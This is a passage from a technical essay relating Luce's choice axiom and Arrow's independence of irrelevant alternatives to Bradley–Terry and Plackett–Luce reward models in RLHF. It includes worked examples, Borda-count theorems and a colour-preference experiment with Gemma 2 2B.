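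Reward-model datasets may not reveal such a failure. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm show that a dataset can contradict Luce's formula only if its menus form a cycle, such as *a* against *b*, *b* against *c* and *c* against *a*. If each response appears in only one comparison, as Sun and colleagues say is typical, there are no cycles, and a separate score for each response could reproduce any choice probabilities. The fit is constrained only because the same network scores every response. The result also implies that choices fix the relative weights of two options only if a chain of overlapping menus connects them. If annotators never compare answers to different prompts, their choices can't determine whether a good answer to one prompt should score higher than a good answer to another.

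### Larger menus and rankings

Using the scores to predict choices from three or more options assumes the full axiom. The diner's 69 per cent for curry on the full menu is such a prediction, and pairwise data alone cannot confirm it. Suppose people split evenly on every pair of three responses. The product rule holds, and Bradley–Terry fits perfectly with three equal scores. Luce's formula then predicts that people who see all three will choose each a third of the time. If they instead choose the third response half the time and the others a quarter each, the odds of the third over the first rise from even to 2 to 1. The axiom is then false for these people, even though Bradley–Terry fits their pairwise choices.

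When a dataset mixes menus of different sizes, the formula can fail in ways that neither the axiom nor the product rule detects directly. In an example from Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, people choose from the menu of *a*, *b* and *c*, and from three pairs that each match one of these with *d*. No menu contains another, and the pairs form no cycle. Yet under the formula, if *a* beats *d* more often than *b* does, *a* has a greater weight than *b*, so people should also pick *a* more often than *b* from the menu of three. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm prove that one condition covers every such case: around any cycle of overlapping menus, the product of the choice probabilities must be the same in both directions.

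The Plackett–Luce model extends the formula to whole rankings. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) describes it as a sequence of softmax choices, each made from the options not yet taken. For three options, this means

> *P*(*a* first, *b* second, *c* third) = *w*(*a*) / (*w*(*a*) + *w*(*b*) + *w*(*c*)) × *w*(*b*) / (*w*(*b*) + *w*(*c*)).

The diner ranks curry first, pizza second and soup third with probability 9/13 × 3/4, or about 0.52. With two options, there is only one choice to make, so the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains how to train a language model on complete rankings by maximising their probability under this formula.

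A developer with an annotator's ranking of four responses can split it into six pairs and fit Bradley–Terry, which imposes only the product rule. Fitting Plackett–Luce to the whole ranking imposes the full axiom, because it assumes that the annotator's first choice from four, second choice from the remaining three and third choice from the last two all depend on the same weights.

Plackett–Luce also assumes that, after making a first choice, the chooser picks from the remaining options as if only those had been offered. Luce's axiom doesn't require this, because it restricts only first choices. In an example from Lambrecht, a chooser picks *a* over *b* and *a* over *c* two-thirds of the time, and is evenly split between *b* and *c*. Asked to rank all three, the chooser gives *abc* half the time, *bac* a quarter of the time and *cab* a quarter of the time. Option *a* comes first twice as often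 as *b* or *c*, which matches the odds in the pairs, so Luce's axiom holds. But *a* ranks above *b* in three-quarters of the rankings, compared with two-thirds of the direct comparisons, and Plackett–Luce doesn't allow that difference.

Whether Luce's axiom holds can also depend on whether people build their rankings from the top or the bottom. Suppose we draw balls at random from an urn with two blue balls, one red ball and one black ball, and rank the colours from first to last in the order they appear. The odds of blue over red for first place are 2 to 1 with or without the black ball. If we instead fill the places from last to first, as when an annotator crosses out the worst response first, those odds are 1 to 2 without the black ball and 2 to 5 with it, so Luce's axiom fails. Luce proved that, trivial cases aside, his axiom cannot hold both for choosing the best option and for choosing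 the worst. Plackett–Luce may therefore fit annotators who pick out the best response first and misfit annotators who eliminate the worst first, even if both groups hold the same opinions.

### Menus the chooser never sees

A tuned language model gives every possible response to a prompt some probability, and it is tempting to ask whether these probabilities satisfy Luce's axiom. The answer depends on what counts as a menu. One option is to form menus by renormalising: take the model's distribution, keep only the responses in *A*, and scale their probabilities up so that they add to one. Writing *π*(*a*) for the model's probability of response *a*, and *π*(*A*) for the total probability of the responses in *A*, we get *P*(*a*, *A*) = *π*(*a*)/*π*(*A*). The axiom then requires

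> *π*(*a*)/*π*(*A*) = *π*(*a*)/*π*(*B*) × *π*(*B*)/*π*(*A*),

which is true of any numbers, because *π*(*B*) cancels. Every fixed distribution with positive probabilities passes this test. If a town has twice as many rainy days as sunny ones, it still has twice as many after we leave out the foggy days, and nobody would conclude that the weather obeys a law of choice. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues explain, following Luce, that the axiom formally amounts to the rule for conditional probabilities. The rule holds automatically when all the menus come from one distribution. When people choose from each menu separately, it is a claim about their behaviour and can be false.

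In the random housemate example, ignoring choices of soup gives different odds from taking soup off the menu. If we record choices from the full menu and ignore the evenings when the pick was soup, the rest split evenly between curry and pizza. These are the same odds as on the full menu, as the axiom requires. But when the restaurant actually stopped serving soup, the odds moved to 3 to 2 in favour of pizza.

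The same holds for the ideal tuned model, because its probabilities are proportional to the original model's probability times exp(*βr*), and these products are Luce weights. If a developer forbids some responses and solves the tuning problem again with the same reward model, the remaining responses keep the same odds relative to one another for any value of *β*. The model that turned the annotators' 60 to 40 split into 58 to 1 therefore passes the renormalised test, as does the model that preserved the split. Passing is not evidence that annotators' choices obey the axiom or that the tuned model represents them well.

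Whether Luce's axiom holds for a language model is an empirical question when the model reads the whole menu. Suppose we ask a model which of two answers is better, then ask again with a third answer added. The odds between the first two can change, because the model can take the third into account when it judges them. Bakshi and colleagues used language models as judges in this way, with menus of three answers.

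## Why do the two share a name, and does either imply the other?

In 1977, Luce called his axiom a "canon of probabilistic rationality" and a natural probabilistic version of Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. According to Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, he had already linked the two in 1957 and 1959. His axiom is a probabilistic version of one condition that Arrow studied, but not of the condition in Arrow's theorem. Neither the theorem's condition nor Luce's axiom implies the other, since some rules satisfy only the first and others only the second.

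### How several conditions came to share a name

The idea behind Arrow's condition is older than its name. Blin traces it to the Marquis de Condorcet, who objected to the Borda count in eighteenth-century France. Condorcet treated a ranking of *x*, *y* and *z* as three separate statements: *x* is better than *y*, *y* is better than *z*, and *x* is better than *z*. He wanted the group's verdict on each pair to depend only on the statements about that pair. The French Academy of Sciences was then using the Borda count in its elections. Condorcet pointed out how easily voters could manipulate it, and Borda replied that his system was only for honest men.

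*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), published in the same year as Arrow's first paper on the subject, introduced a different condition that economists also call IIA. It applies to two people who must agree on one outcome. Suppose Nadia and Tom would settle on pizza when curry, pizza and soup are available. If the restaurant runs out of soup, Nash's condition requires them to settle on pizza again. Peters and Wakker (1991), in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group Preferences*, report Nash's argument that agreeing on pizza commits the pair to less when there are fewer other dishes to give up. They think Nash may have been treating the two bargainers as a single decision-maker with its own preference.

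Nash's condition, like Arrow's, is about a group, but it concerns changes in the menu rather than in people's rankings. Luce's axiom also compares menus, so it is closer to Nash's condition than to Arrow's. If a chooser always picks the same option from a given menu, every choice probability is zero or one. Suppose this chooser picks *x* from menu *A*, and *x* is also in the smaller menu *B*. Luce's equation, *P*(*x*, *A*) = *P*(*x*, *B*) × *P*(*B*, *A*), becomes 1 = *P*(*x*, *B*) × 1. The chooser must therefore pick *x* from *B* too, as Nash's condition requires.

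In *The Choice Axiom of Luce and Stochastic Social Decisions*, a paper from the mid-1980s, Pattanaik and Barrett call Luce's axiom the probabilistic version of a principle that appears in various forms in Nash's paper and in 1954 work on decision-making by Herman Chernoff and by Roy Radner and Jacob Marschak. In a note, they warn readers not to confuse this principle with Arrow's "entirely different property" of the same name.

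In a 1973 sentence that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues quote, Paramesh Ray wrote that Luce's condition "falls in a different category altogether" from Arrow's because it concerns probabilistic choices. Ray was right to separate them, but the main difference is that Luce's axiom compares menus, while Arrow's condition compares profiles of individual preferences. Probability matters less, because Luce's axiom also applies to someone whose choices never vary, and Pattanaik and Barrett restate Arrow's condition for choice probabilities without turning it into Luce's axiom.

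### Arrow's other condition

Arrow also worked on the choices of a single person. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues credit him with a version of the *weak axiom of revealed preference* in works of 1948 and 1959. Paul Samuelson introduced the original axiom in 1938 to study what shoppers' purchases reveal about their preferences. For someone who always picks exactly one option, the axiom requires that the choice stay the same when options the person did not choose are removed. A diner who picks curry from the full menu must still pick curry when the menu is cut to curry and pizza.

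When the diner picks one option at a time, this is Nash's condition with a single chooser instead of two bargainers. Lahiri (1995), in *A Comment on Nashs Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives Assumption for Choice Problems*, notes that Arrow's version and Nash's are formally equivalent in this case. Peters and Wakker add that Luce's 1959 condition is also equivalent for choosers who always pick a single option. Much of the confusion over the name is understandable, because several conditions called IIA are the same in simple settings, though Arrow's condition on aggregation rules is not one of them.

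Arrow's version of the weak axiom also allows ties. Write *C*(*A*) for the set of options that the chooser is willing to pick from menu *A*. The axiom is then:

> If *B* is part of *A* and contains at least one option in *C*(*A*), then *C*(*B*) consists of exactly those options in *C*(*A*) that are also in *B*.

Under the axiom, a diner who would accept either curry or pizza from the full menu must still accept either when soup runs out. The axiom also restricts what happens when a menu grows. If a diner would accept either curry or pizza when those are the only dishes, adding soup may make soup the only acceptable dish, but if curry remains acceptable, pizza must too.

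Arrow showed in 1959 that a chooser who satisfies the weak axiom on every finite menu acts as if following a ranking, possibly with ties. To see why the preferences can't be circular, suppose a diner picks curry over pizza, pizza over soup and soup over curry. Whichever dish the diner picks from all three, there is another dish the diner picks over it in a pair. If the diner picks curry from the three, for example, the weak axiom requires picking curry over soup as well, but the diner picks soup.

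The argument needs a menu that contains exactly those three dishes. Bargaining problems often have no such menu, because if two outcomes are possible, so is every mixture of them. Peters and Wakker show that Nash's condition still guarantees that the bargainers act on some consistent set of pairwise preferences, but these preferences can form a cycle. Even if the bargainers never pass up an outcome that is better for one of them and worse for none, a cycle can occur with four outcomes for two bargainers and with three outcomes for three. How much Nash's condition implies therefore depends on which menus the chooser faces, as with Luce's axiom.

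### The theorem of 2021

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues proved exactly how Luce's axiom and the weak axiom are related. Their theorem drops the assumption that the chooser picks every option on a menu with some positive probability. Call an option *possible* on a menu if the chooser picks it with positive probability. The chooser's probabilities satisfy Luce's axiom exactly when two things are true:

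- The possible options obey the weak axiom of revealed preference.
- If a menu shrinks from *A* to *B*, and *B* still contains some of the options that were possible on *A*, the new probabilities are the old ones conditional on the pick being in *B*.

The proof uses only Luce's equation, *P*(*a*, *A*) = *P*(*a*, *B*) × *P*(*B*, *A*). Suppose *P*(*B*, *A*) is positive, so that *B* contains at least one option that is possible on *A*. Then *P*(*a*, *A*) is positive exactly when *P*(*a*, *B*) is, so the options in *B* that are possible on *A* are exactly those possible on *B*, as the weak axiom requires. Dividing the equation by *P*(*B*, *A*) gives *P*(*a*, *B*) = *P*(*a*, *A*)/*P*(*B*, *A*), which is the rule for conditional probabilities. Conversely, if the possible options obey the weak axiom and the probabilities follow this rule, Luce's equation holds whenever *P*(*B*, *A*) is positive.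 It also holds when *P*(*B*, *A*) is zero, because both sides are then zero.

A chooser who satisfies the axiom therefore acts as if choosing in two steps. The first step narrows the menu to the highest-ranked options, which may be tied, and the second selects among them with probabilities proportional to fixed weights. Suppose a diner ranks curry and pizza equally, gives them weights of 9 and 3, and eats soup only when neither is available. From the full menu, the diner takes curry 75 per cent of the time, pizza 25 per cent and soup never. Offered only pizza and soup, the diner always takes pizza.

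Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues connect this two-step choice to the theory that people add Gumbel noise to each option's score and pick the option with the highest total. Suppose curry and pizza are each worth one unit more to the diner than soup, and the noise includes fixed biases corresponding to weights of 9 for curry, 3 for pizza and 1 for soup. When the noise has its standard size, the diner picks soup 3 per cent of the time. If the noise and the biases shrink to a fifth of that size, the figure falls below 0.1 per cent, while the odds of curry over pizza stay at 3 to 1. As the noise and the biases shrink towards zero, the diner almost always picks one of the dishes with the highest value, and the biases determine the odds between those dishes.

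They also interpret the size of the noise as the cost of information. When that cost is almost zero, the chooser identifies the best options without error, and prior beliefs affect only the choice among them.

The weak axiom is part of Luce's axiom, but how much it constrains choices depends on which options have a positive probability. If the chooser always picks the same option from a given menu, there are no ties to break and the weak axiom is all that Luce's axiom requires. If every option on every menu has a positive probability, the set of possible choices is always the whole menu, so the weak axiom holds automatically. The random housemate, who might pick any dish from any menu, therefore satisfies the weak axiom while violating Luce's. Reward models also satisfy the weak axiom automatically, because exponentiated scores are always positive. For them, the only substantive requirement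 of Luce's axiom is the rule for conditional probabilities, and Arrow's work on the weak axiom does not bear on whether annotators' choices follow that rule.

Luce's 1977 remark is therefore defensible if Arrow's "famed principle" means the weak axiom. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues say that writers typically treat the two as the same, and their 2021 theorem supports Luce on that reading. They also present the theorem as the missing link between the conditions that Ray had separated. But according to Blin, who cites Ray's note, the note compared Luce's condition with Arrow's condition on aggregation rules. The theorem has a single chooser and no profile, so it cannot connect Luce's axiom to a condition that compares profiles.

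### A rule for each combination

We can test both conditions on a rule that, given any profile, assigns a choice probability to every option on every menu. Luce's axiom holds if, for a fixed profile, the odds between two options are the same on every menu that contains both. Arrow's original condition, which is about choices, holds if the rule gives the same probabilities on a menu under two profiles whenever each person's ranking of the options on that menu is the same in both.

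The examples use three voters, who rank the options *a*, *b*, *c*; *b*, *a*, *c*; and *c*, *b*, *a*.

| | Luce's axiom holds | Luce's axiom fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Arrow's condition holds** | Ordinary dictatorship: always take the first voter's favourite from the menu | Random dictatorship: draw a voter and take that voter's favourite from the menu |
| **Arrow's condition fails** | Choosing in proportion to points that options earn on the full list | Ranking the options on a menu by their share of first-place votes |

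An ordinary dictatorship satisfies Arrow's condition because only the dictator's ranking of the options on the menu matters. It also satisfies Luce's axiom because the choices follow a single ranking without ties.

*Random dictatorship* draws one voter, each equally likely, and takes that voter's favourite from the menu. The random housemate is this rule applied to the five housemates. On the menu of *a* and *b*, the first voter would take *a* and the other two *b*, so the odds of *a* over *b* are 1 to 2. When *c* is also available, the third voter takes *c* and the odds become 1 to 1, so Luce's axiom fails. Arrow's condition still holds for choices, because each voter's favourite on a menu depends only on how that voter ranks the options on it.

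One rule that satisfies Luce's axiom but not Arrow's condition gives each option three points for a first place on a voter's full list, two for a second and one for a third. The totals are 6 for *a*, 7 for *b* and 5 for *c*. The rule then chooses from any menu with probabilities proportional to these totals, which stay the same when options are removed. They are Luce weights, so the odds of *a* over *b* are 6 to 7 whether or not *c* is on the menu. If the third voter switches from *c*, *b*, *a* to *b*, *c*, *a*, the total for *b* rises to 8 and the odds become 6 to 8. No voter has changed how they rank *a* against *b*, so Arrow's condition fails even when those two are the only options on the menu. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to people's comparisons belongs in the same cell of the table.

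The fourth rule uses the same numbers as random dictatorship, but to rank the options. It violates the pairwise version of Arrow's condition, as the housemates' count of first places did. All three options start out tied, but if the third voter again switches to *b*, *c*, *a*, then *b* beats *a*. Luce's axiom also fails for the shares used for the ranking, since the odds of *a* over *b* still depend on whether *c* is available.

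The choice and ranking versions of Arrow's condition are equivalent only when one collective ranking determines the choice from every menu. Random dictatorship has no such ranking, so the same shares can satisfy the condition as choice probabilities and violate it as a ranking. Adding Luce's axiom would remove this discrepancy, because the odds of *a* over *b* on the full menu would then equal the odds on the menu of *a* and *b* alone, and by Arrow's condition those depend only on how people compare *a* with *b*.

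### What follows from assuming both

A rule can satisfy both conditions without being a dictatorship. For example, it could ignore the voters and give every option on the menu an equal chance. The odds between any two options would always be even, so nobody's opinion of a third could affect them. But the group would choose *b* as often as *a* even if every voter preferred *a*.

Pattanaik and Barrett ask which rules remain possible if they must also respect unanimous opinions. Their model has at least two people and at least three options. Each person has choice probabilities rather than a ranking, and the rule turns these into choice probabilities for the group. Both individual and group probabilities must satisfy a version of Luce's axiom that applies when no pairwise choice is certain. They must also satisfy *regularity*, which says that adding options to a menu never makes an existing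 option more likely to be picked.

The rule must meet two requirements, both about pairs. The probabilistic version of Arrow's condition requires that if each person's probability of picking *a* over *b* is the same in two profiles, the group's probability must also be the same in both. Unanimity requires that if everyone picks *a* over *b* with probability at least *t*, the group must do so too.

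Under these assumptions, Pattanaik and Barrett prove that there is one person whose choice probabilities the group copies on every menu, whatever the others' probabilities are. This is stricter than dictatorship in Arrow's theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that other people can still influence the result when Arrow's dictator is indifferent between two options. In Pattanaik and Barrett's theorem, if the dictator picks curry over pizza half the time, the group must do the same.

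An early step in the proof shows how one person's power spreads from pair to pair. Suppose everyone is certain to pick pizza over soup. By unanimity, the group is certain as well, and by regularity it will never pick soup when curry is also on the menu. The group therefore picks either curry or pizza from the full menu, and by regularity it picks curry exactly as often as when those two are the only options. Removing pizza from the full menu cannot make curry less likely, so the group must pick curry over soup at least as often as it picks curry over pizza. By Arrow's condition, the same is true in every profile with the same individual probabilities for those two pairs, even if people in that profile are not certain to pick pizza over soup.

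Earlier theorems had instead assumed that the group's probabilities could have come from a lottery over rankings. Random dictatorship fits this assumption when each voter has a ranking. According to Pattanaik and Barrett, most of those theorems showed only that power over pairs is *subadditive*, meaning that two groups have no more power together than the sum of their separate powers. Andrew McLennan showed that the powers add up exactly if there are at least six options, as they do when each voter has an equal chance of being drawn. Power can then be shared among many people, whereas assuming Luce's axiom instead leaves all of it with one person.

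This conclusion depends on allowing people to choose with certainty. Suppose Nadia and Tom always choose with probabilities strictly between zero and one. Nadia picks curry over pizza and pizza over soup with probability 0.75 each, while Tom picks each option in every pair with probability 0.5. The table compares two ways to combine their choices.

| | Nadia | Tom | Average of their probabilities | Average of their scores |
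|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry over pizza | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| Pizza over soup | 0.750 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| Curry over soup | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| Curry over soup, as the product rule requires | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.735 | 0.750 |

Averaging their probabilities amounts to picking Nadia or Tom at random to make the choice. Each person's probabilities satisfy the product rule, but the average does not, so it violates Luce's axiom. Averaging their scores keeps the product rule, because the averages are also scores. It also satisfies the probabilistic version of Arrow's condition, because the group's score gap between curry and pizza is the average of Nadia's and Tom's gaps, and each person's gap depends only on how often they pick curry over pizza. If both people's probabilities are at least *t*, so is the group's. Score averaging therefore meets every requirement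 in the theorem without making Nadia or Tom a dictator.

The method fails when people's choices are certain. If Nadia always picks curry over pizza and Tom always picks pizza over curry, their score gaps are infinite in opposite directions and have no average. By the theorem, no convention for handling such cases can satisfy all the requirements. Arrow's voters are always in this position because a strict ranking shows only which option a person prefers. A choice probability such as 0.75 also shows how consistently they prefer it.

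To average scores, a developer would also have to estimate them separately for every annotator, which ordinary reward-model training does not do.

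## Does fitting a reward model violate Arrow's condition?

Ordinary reward-model training pools everyone's comparisons and fits one set of scores to them. This violates Arrow's condition when treated as a rule for combining people's rankings. If every pair of responses is compared equally often and each response can take any score, the fitted scores rank the responses by Borda count, so opinions about a third response can reverse the order of two others. The violation does not occur on data that obey the product rule.

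### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda count

Write *p*(*a*, *b*) for the fraction of people who prefer *a* to *b*, *s*(*a*) for the score of *a*, and *σ* for the logistic function. With very many comparisons, spread equally over all pairs, training minimises the loss

> *L* = −(the sum of *p*(*a*, *b*) × ln *σ*(*s*(*a*) − *s*(*b*)) over all ordered pairs of different options).

The derivative of the loss with respect to *s*(*a*) is

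> (the sum of *σ*(*s*(*a*) − *s*(*b*)) over every rival *b*) − (the sum of *p*(*a*, *b*) over every rival *b*).

If *a* meets each rival once, the first sum is the number of wins the model predicts for *a*, and the second is its average number of wins in the data. At the minimum, the derivative is zero for every option, so each option's predicted wins equal its observed wins. Multiplying the observed wins by the number of people gives the Borda count.

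The remaining step is to show that an option with more wins has a higher score. Two options face slightly different rivals, because each is a rival of the other. Halpern and colleagues remove this difference by letting each option meet itself and win half the time, which adds one half to both sums. The predicted wins of an option with score *t* are then *F*(*t*), the sum of *σ*(*t* − *s*(*b*)) over all options *b*. *F* is the same function for every option, and it increases with *t* because each term does. An option with more wins must therefore have a higher score, and options with equal wins must have equal scores.

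The loss has no minimum if the options fall into two groups and everybody prefers every option in the first group to every option in the second. Widening the gap between the two groups' scores then always reduces the loss, so the gap grows without limit. The ranking by score still approaches the Borda order as this happens.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of predicted and observed wins to Ernst Zermelo, whose work on the model predates Bradley and Terry's. Bradley and Terry rediscovered the equality, as did Ford. They all assumed that the Bradley–Terry model had generated the data. The theorem above doesn't need that assumption, which makes it useful when annotators disagree. Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem in nearly this form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF.

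### Two profiles that differ only over green

Maura-Rivero and colleagues use a profile of five people and three colours, which appears below as Profile 1. In Profile 2, some of the five have changed their minds about green.

| | Two voters | Two voters | One voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile 1 | red, green, blue | blue, red, green | blue, red, green |
| Profile 2 | red, blue, green | blue, red, green | blue, green, red |

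In both profiles, the first two voters prefer red to blue and the other three prefer blue to red. Arrow's condition therefore requires a rule to rank red and blue the same way in both. The next table shows the scores from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair, with green's score set to zero.

| | Profile 1 | Profile 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Borda counts of red, blue and green | 7, 6, 2 | 6, 8, 1 |
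| Share of voters who prefer red to blue | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Red's score | 1.546 | 1.894 |
| Blue's score | 1.241 | 2.599 |
| Predicted probability of red over blue | 0.576 | 0.331 |
| Predicted choice of red from all three | 0.513 | 0.315 |
| Predicted choice of blue from all three | 0.378 | 0.638 |

In Profile 1, red scores 0.305 more than blue, although three of the five voters prefer blue. In Profile 2, blue scores 0.705 more than red. The order reversed even though no voter changed their ranking of red against blue, so the fit violates Arrow's condition.

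We can use the theorem to check these scores. In Profile 1, the model predicts that red beats blue with probability 0.576 and green with probability 0.824. These add up to 1.4 wins per voter, or 7 for five voters, which is red's Borda count. In Profile 2, the corresponding probabilities are 0.331 and 0.869, which add up to 1.2, or 6 wins.

Both fitted models still satisfy Luce's axiom, as fitted scores always do. The Profile 1 model predicts odds of 1.36 to 1 for red over blue, and the Profile 2 model predicts 0.49 to 1, whether or not green is on the menu.

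In Profile 1, everybody prefers red to green, but this does little to help red in its direct comparison with blue. The reward model, however, has only one score for red. Fitting the unanimous preference for red over green requires raising that score, which also raises the predicted probability that red is preferred to blue.

### When the violation disappears

The two profiles produce a reversal because no set of scores reproduces all three observed frequencies at once. Such scores do exist when the frequencies obey the product rule, which is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry model. They minimise the loss for every pair at once, so the fitted gap between red and blue is the logarithm of the observed odds of red over blue and does not depend on any comparison with green.

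Two large populations illustrate this. In both, 40 per cent of people prefer red to blue, but the second population thinks less of green.

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Red over green | 0.600 | 0.800 |
| Blue over green | 0.692 | 0.857 |
| Blue's score minus red's | 0.405 | 0.405 |

Fitting a reward model therefore satisfies Arrow's condition among profiles whose pooled frequencies obey the product rule. It also agrees with the majority on every pair, since an option has the higher score exactly when more than half of the people prefer it. This does not conflict with Arrow's theorem, because the product rule excludes many profiles.

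This connects the two conditions in one direction. If people's choices satisfy Luce's axiom, their pairwise frequencies obey the product rule, so fitting a reward model to those frequencies cannot violate Arrow's condition. But the fitting can violate Arrow's condition even when the fitted model itself satisfies Luce's axiom.

There is little reason to expect a group that disagrees to produce such frequencies. Averaging Nadia's and Tom's choice probabilities broke the product rule even though each person's probabilities obeyed it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) measures the failure by adding up the log-odds around a cycle of three responses. Under the product rule the sum is zero. If two-thirds of annotators prefer the first response to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, the sum is 3 ln 2, or about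 2.08. The paper proves a lower bound on the extra loss from using a single score per response. The bound grows with the square of this sum, so more data of the same kind would not let such scores fit these preferences.

### How often each pair is compared

The Borda result also depends on comparing every pair equally often. If some pairs are compared more often than others, each option's predicted wins still equal its observed wins when the loss is minimized. But the options no longer face the same mix of rivals, so an option with more wins may not get a higher score.

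Suppose developers working with Profile 1 collect twice as many comparisons between red and blue as between either of them and green. Red and blue then get equal scores, and each has a predicted probability of 0.8 of beating green. Red's predicted wins are 2 × 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.8, which matches its observed wins of 2 × 0.4 + 1. If the developers instead collect four times as many, the predicted probability that red beats blue falls to about 0.45 and blue comes first.

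Developers often sample the responses from a language model. Halpern and colleagues consider comparisons in which both responses are drawn independently from the same distribution. The fit then ranks each response by its chance of beating another random draw, which is a weighted Borda count. In Profile 1, red comes first only if green makes up more than a fifth of the draws, because red's win rate is 0.4 higher than blue's against green but 0.1 lower against either red or blue, counting a response compared with itself as half a win.

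Changing the mix of comparisons doesn't change the profile, so this sensitivity does not itself violate Arrow's condition. The two are related, however, because the mix determines how much opinions of green count in the ranking of red and blue. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also treats the dependence on sampled comparisons as a limitation of RLHF, using three types of annotator whose majority preferences form a cycle. When the product rule holds, the mix doesn't matter either, provided there are enough comparisons to connect all the options.

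### Reward functions that cannot take every form

In the Borda theorem, each response can have any score. A real reward model computes scores from features of the prompt and the response, which rules out some rankings. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) give an example in which three responses have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2, and the score is that feature times a constant. The scores can only rise or fall as the feature increases, so only two of the six strict rankings are possible.

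Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied rules of this kind, where the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features and each annotator's ranking also follows from some weighted sum of them. They proved that fitting the weights with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with many other convex losses, can violate unanimity, meaning that a response every annotator prefers to another can still get the lower score. The unrestricted fit can't do this when every pair is compared equally often, because it then ranks responses by Borda count, which respects unanimity.

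Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the counterexample in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. Each response has two features. Responses *a*, *b* and *c* have feature values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and each has a near-copy. A larger group of annotators judges responses by the sum of the two features, so it ranks *a* first, *b* second and *c* third. A smaller group prefers a lower first feature, so it ranks *c* first, *b* second and *a* third. On these three responses, the best compromise gives *b* a score halfway between those of *a* and *c*, and a weighted sum of the features can do this only if the second feature has zero weight.

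Suppose the near-copy of *c*, called *c*′, has features (−0.01, 0.02). Both groups prefer *c*′ to *c*, the first because the sum is higher and the second because the first feature is lower. If the near-copies are close enough to the originals, the fitted weights hardly change, so the reward still depends almost entirely on the first feature and *c*′ scores below *c*. Nasipuri and colleagues found an incorrect value in Ge and colleagues' proof, but say that correcting it establishes the result.

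The example also violates Arrow's condition. Suppose the smaller group adopts the larger group's opinions. Everybody still prefers *c*′ to *c*, but now that all annotators agree, the weights can match every comparison and *c*′ moves above *c*. The order of *c* and *c*′ has reversed because some people changed their minds about *a* and *b*. Restricting the reward function therefore adds a failure of unanimity without removing the failure of Arrow's condition.

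Unanimity can fail even when annotators don't disagree. Hollender and Kraiczy describe a single annotator who compares three responses, with a limit on the overall size of the model's weights. In two of the three pairs the responses are far apart, and in the third they are close together. Ranking the distant pairs correctly by a wide margin reduces the loss more than ranking the close pair correctly, so the fitted model reverses the close pair. When annotators disagree, no explicit limit is needed, because large score differences increase the loss on every disputed pair.

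More flexible reward functions do not necessarily restore unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. For weighted sums of features, they show that changing the data can restore unanimity in an idealised setting where the differences between compared responses point equally often in every direction and all have the same length. Even there, the fitted ranking can differ from a consistent majority ranking.

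Nasipuri and colleagues instead keep the weighted sum and add a separate correction to each response's score. They look for the smallest total correction that makes the scores respect every unanimous preference, and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. Responses outside the dataset have no corrections, so they must be scored with the weighted sum alone. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the weighted sum for the comparisons it gets wrong. On a dataset with labels from individual annotators, this version's weighted sum violated 16 per cent fewer unanimous and majority preferences than a Bradley–Terry fit of the same form.

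These theorems show that failures can occur, but not how common they are in large reward models, which learn their features during training instead of taking them as fixed. Dong and colleagues find that richer features have a drawback as well as a benefit. Responses with identical features must get identical scores, so poor features lose information about which response people prefer. Richer features separate the responses but also expose more cycles in the pooled preferences, which no scores can fit. In experiments with preferences over jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total excess loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

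### The colour experiment

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the prediction for Profile 1 by training copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. For each comparison, they drew two colours at random, then drew an annotator from a simulated population and recorded which colour that annotator preferred. Each dataset contained 2,048 comparisons. They trained one copy of Gemma as the reward model. They prompted another copy for its favourite colour and tuned it to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

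With red, green and blue available, the tuned model output red with probability close to one, although 60 per cent of the simulated population preferred blue to both other colours. With only red and blue available, the probability of red was close to zero and the model output blue. These results match the Borda counts. In a dataset of 2,048 comparisons from Profile 1, red should win about 956, blue about 819 and green about 273. Without green, blue should win 60 per cent of the comparisons.

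However, the answers are nearly certain because of the tuning. The ideal fit to Profile 1 puts red only 0.305 above blue, but the researchers tuned the model without a penalty for moving away from the original, which favours the highest score however small its lead. With a penalty (*β* = 1) and three colours that start out equally probable, the ideal tuned model would answer red 51 per cent of the time, blue 38 per cent and green 11 per cent.

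The experiment also doesn't quite test Arrow's condition, because the researchers removed green from the comparisons and the prompt, which changes the menu. The conclusion still follows for an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit, because removing green has the same effect on the order of red and blue as moving it to last place in everyone's ranking, as with the Borda count. A direct test would be to keep all three colours in the prompt and retrain on Profile 2, where the answer should change to blue under the Borda count.

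The researchers also trained a model to approximate a maximal lottery, a method covered in a later section. This model answered blue almost every time with either set of colours.

### When labels record only the winner

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works well in practice if it violates so many conditions from voting theory. Their answer depends on assumptions about the data that they call mild. According to Dong and colleagues, Xiao et al. assume that a single evaluator labels each comparison, and find that RLHF then satisfies *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires a rule to return the majority's ranking whenever the majority preferences form one. Profile 1 seems to contradict this finding, since majorities there rank blue first, red second and green third, but the fit puts red first.

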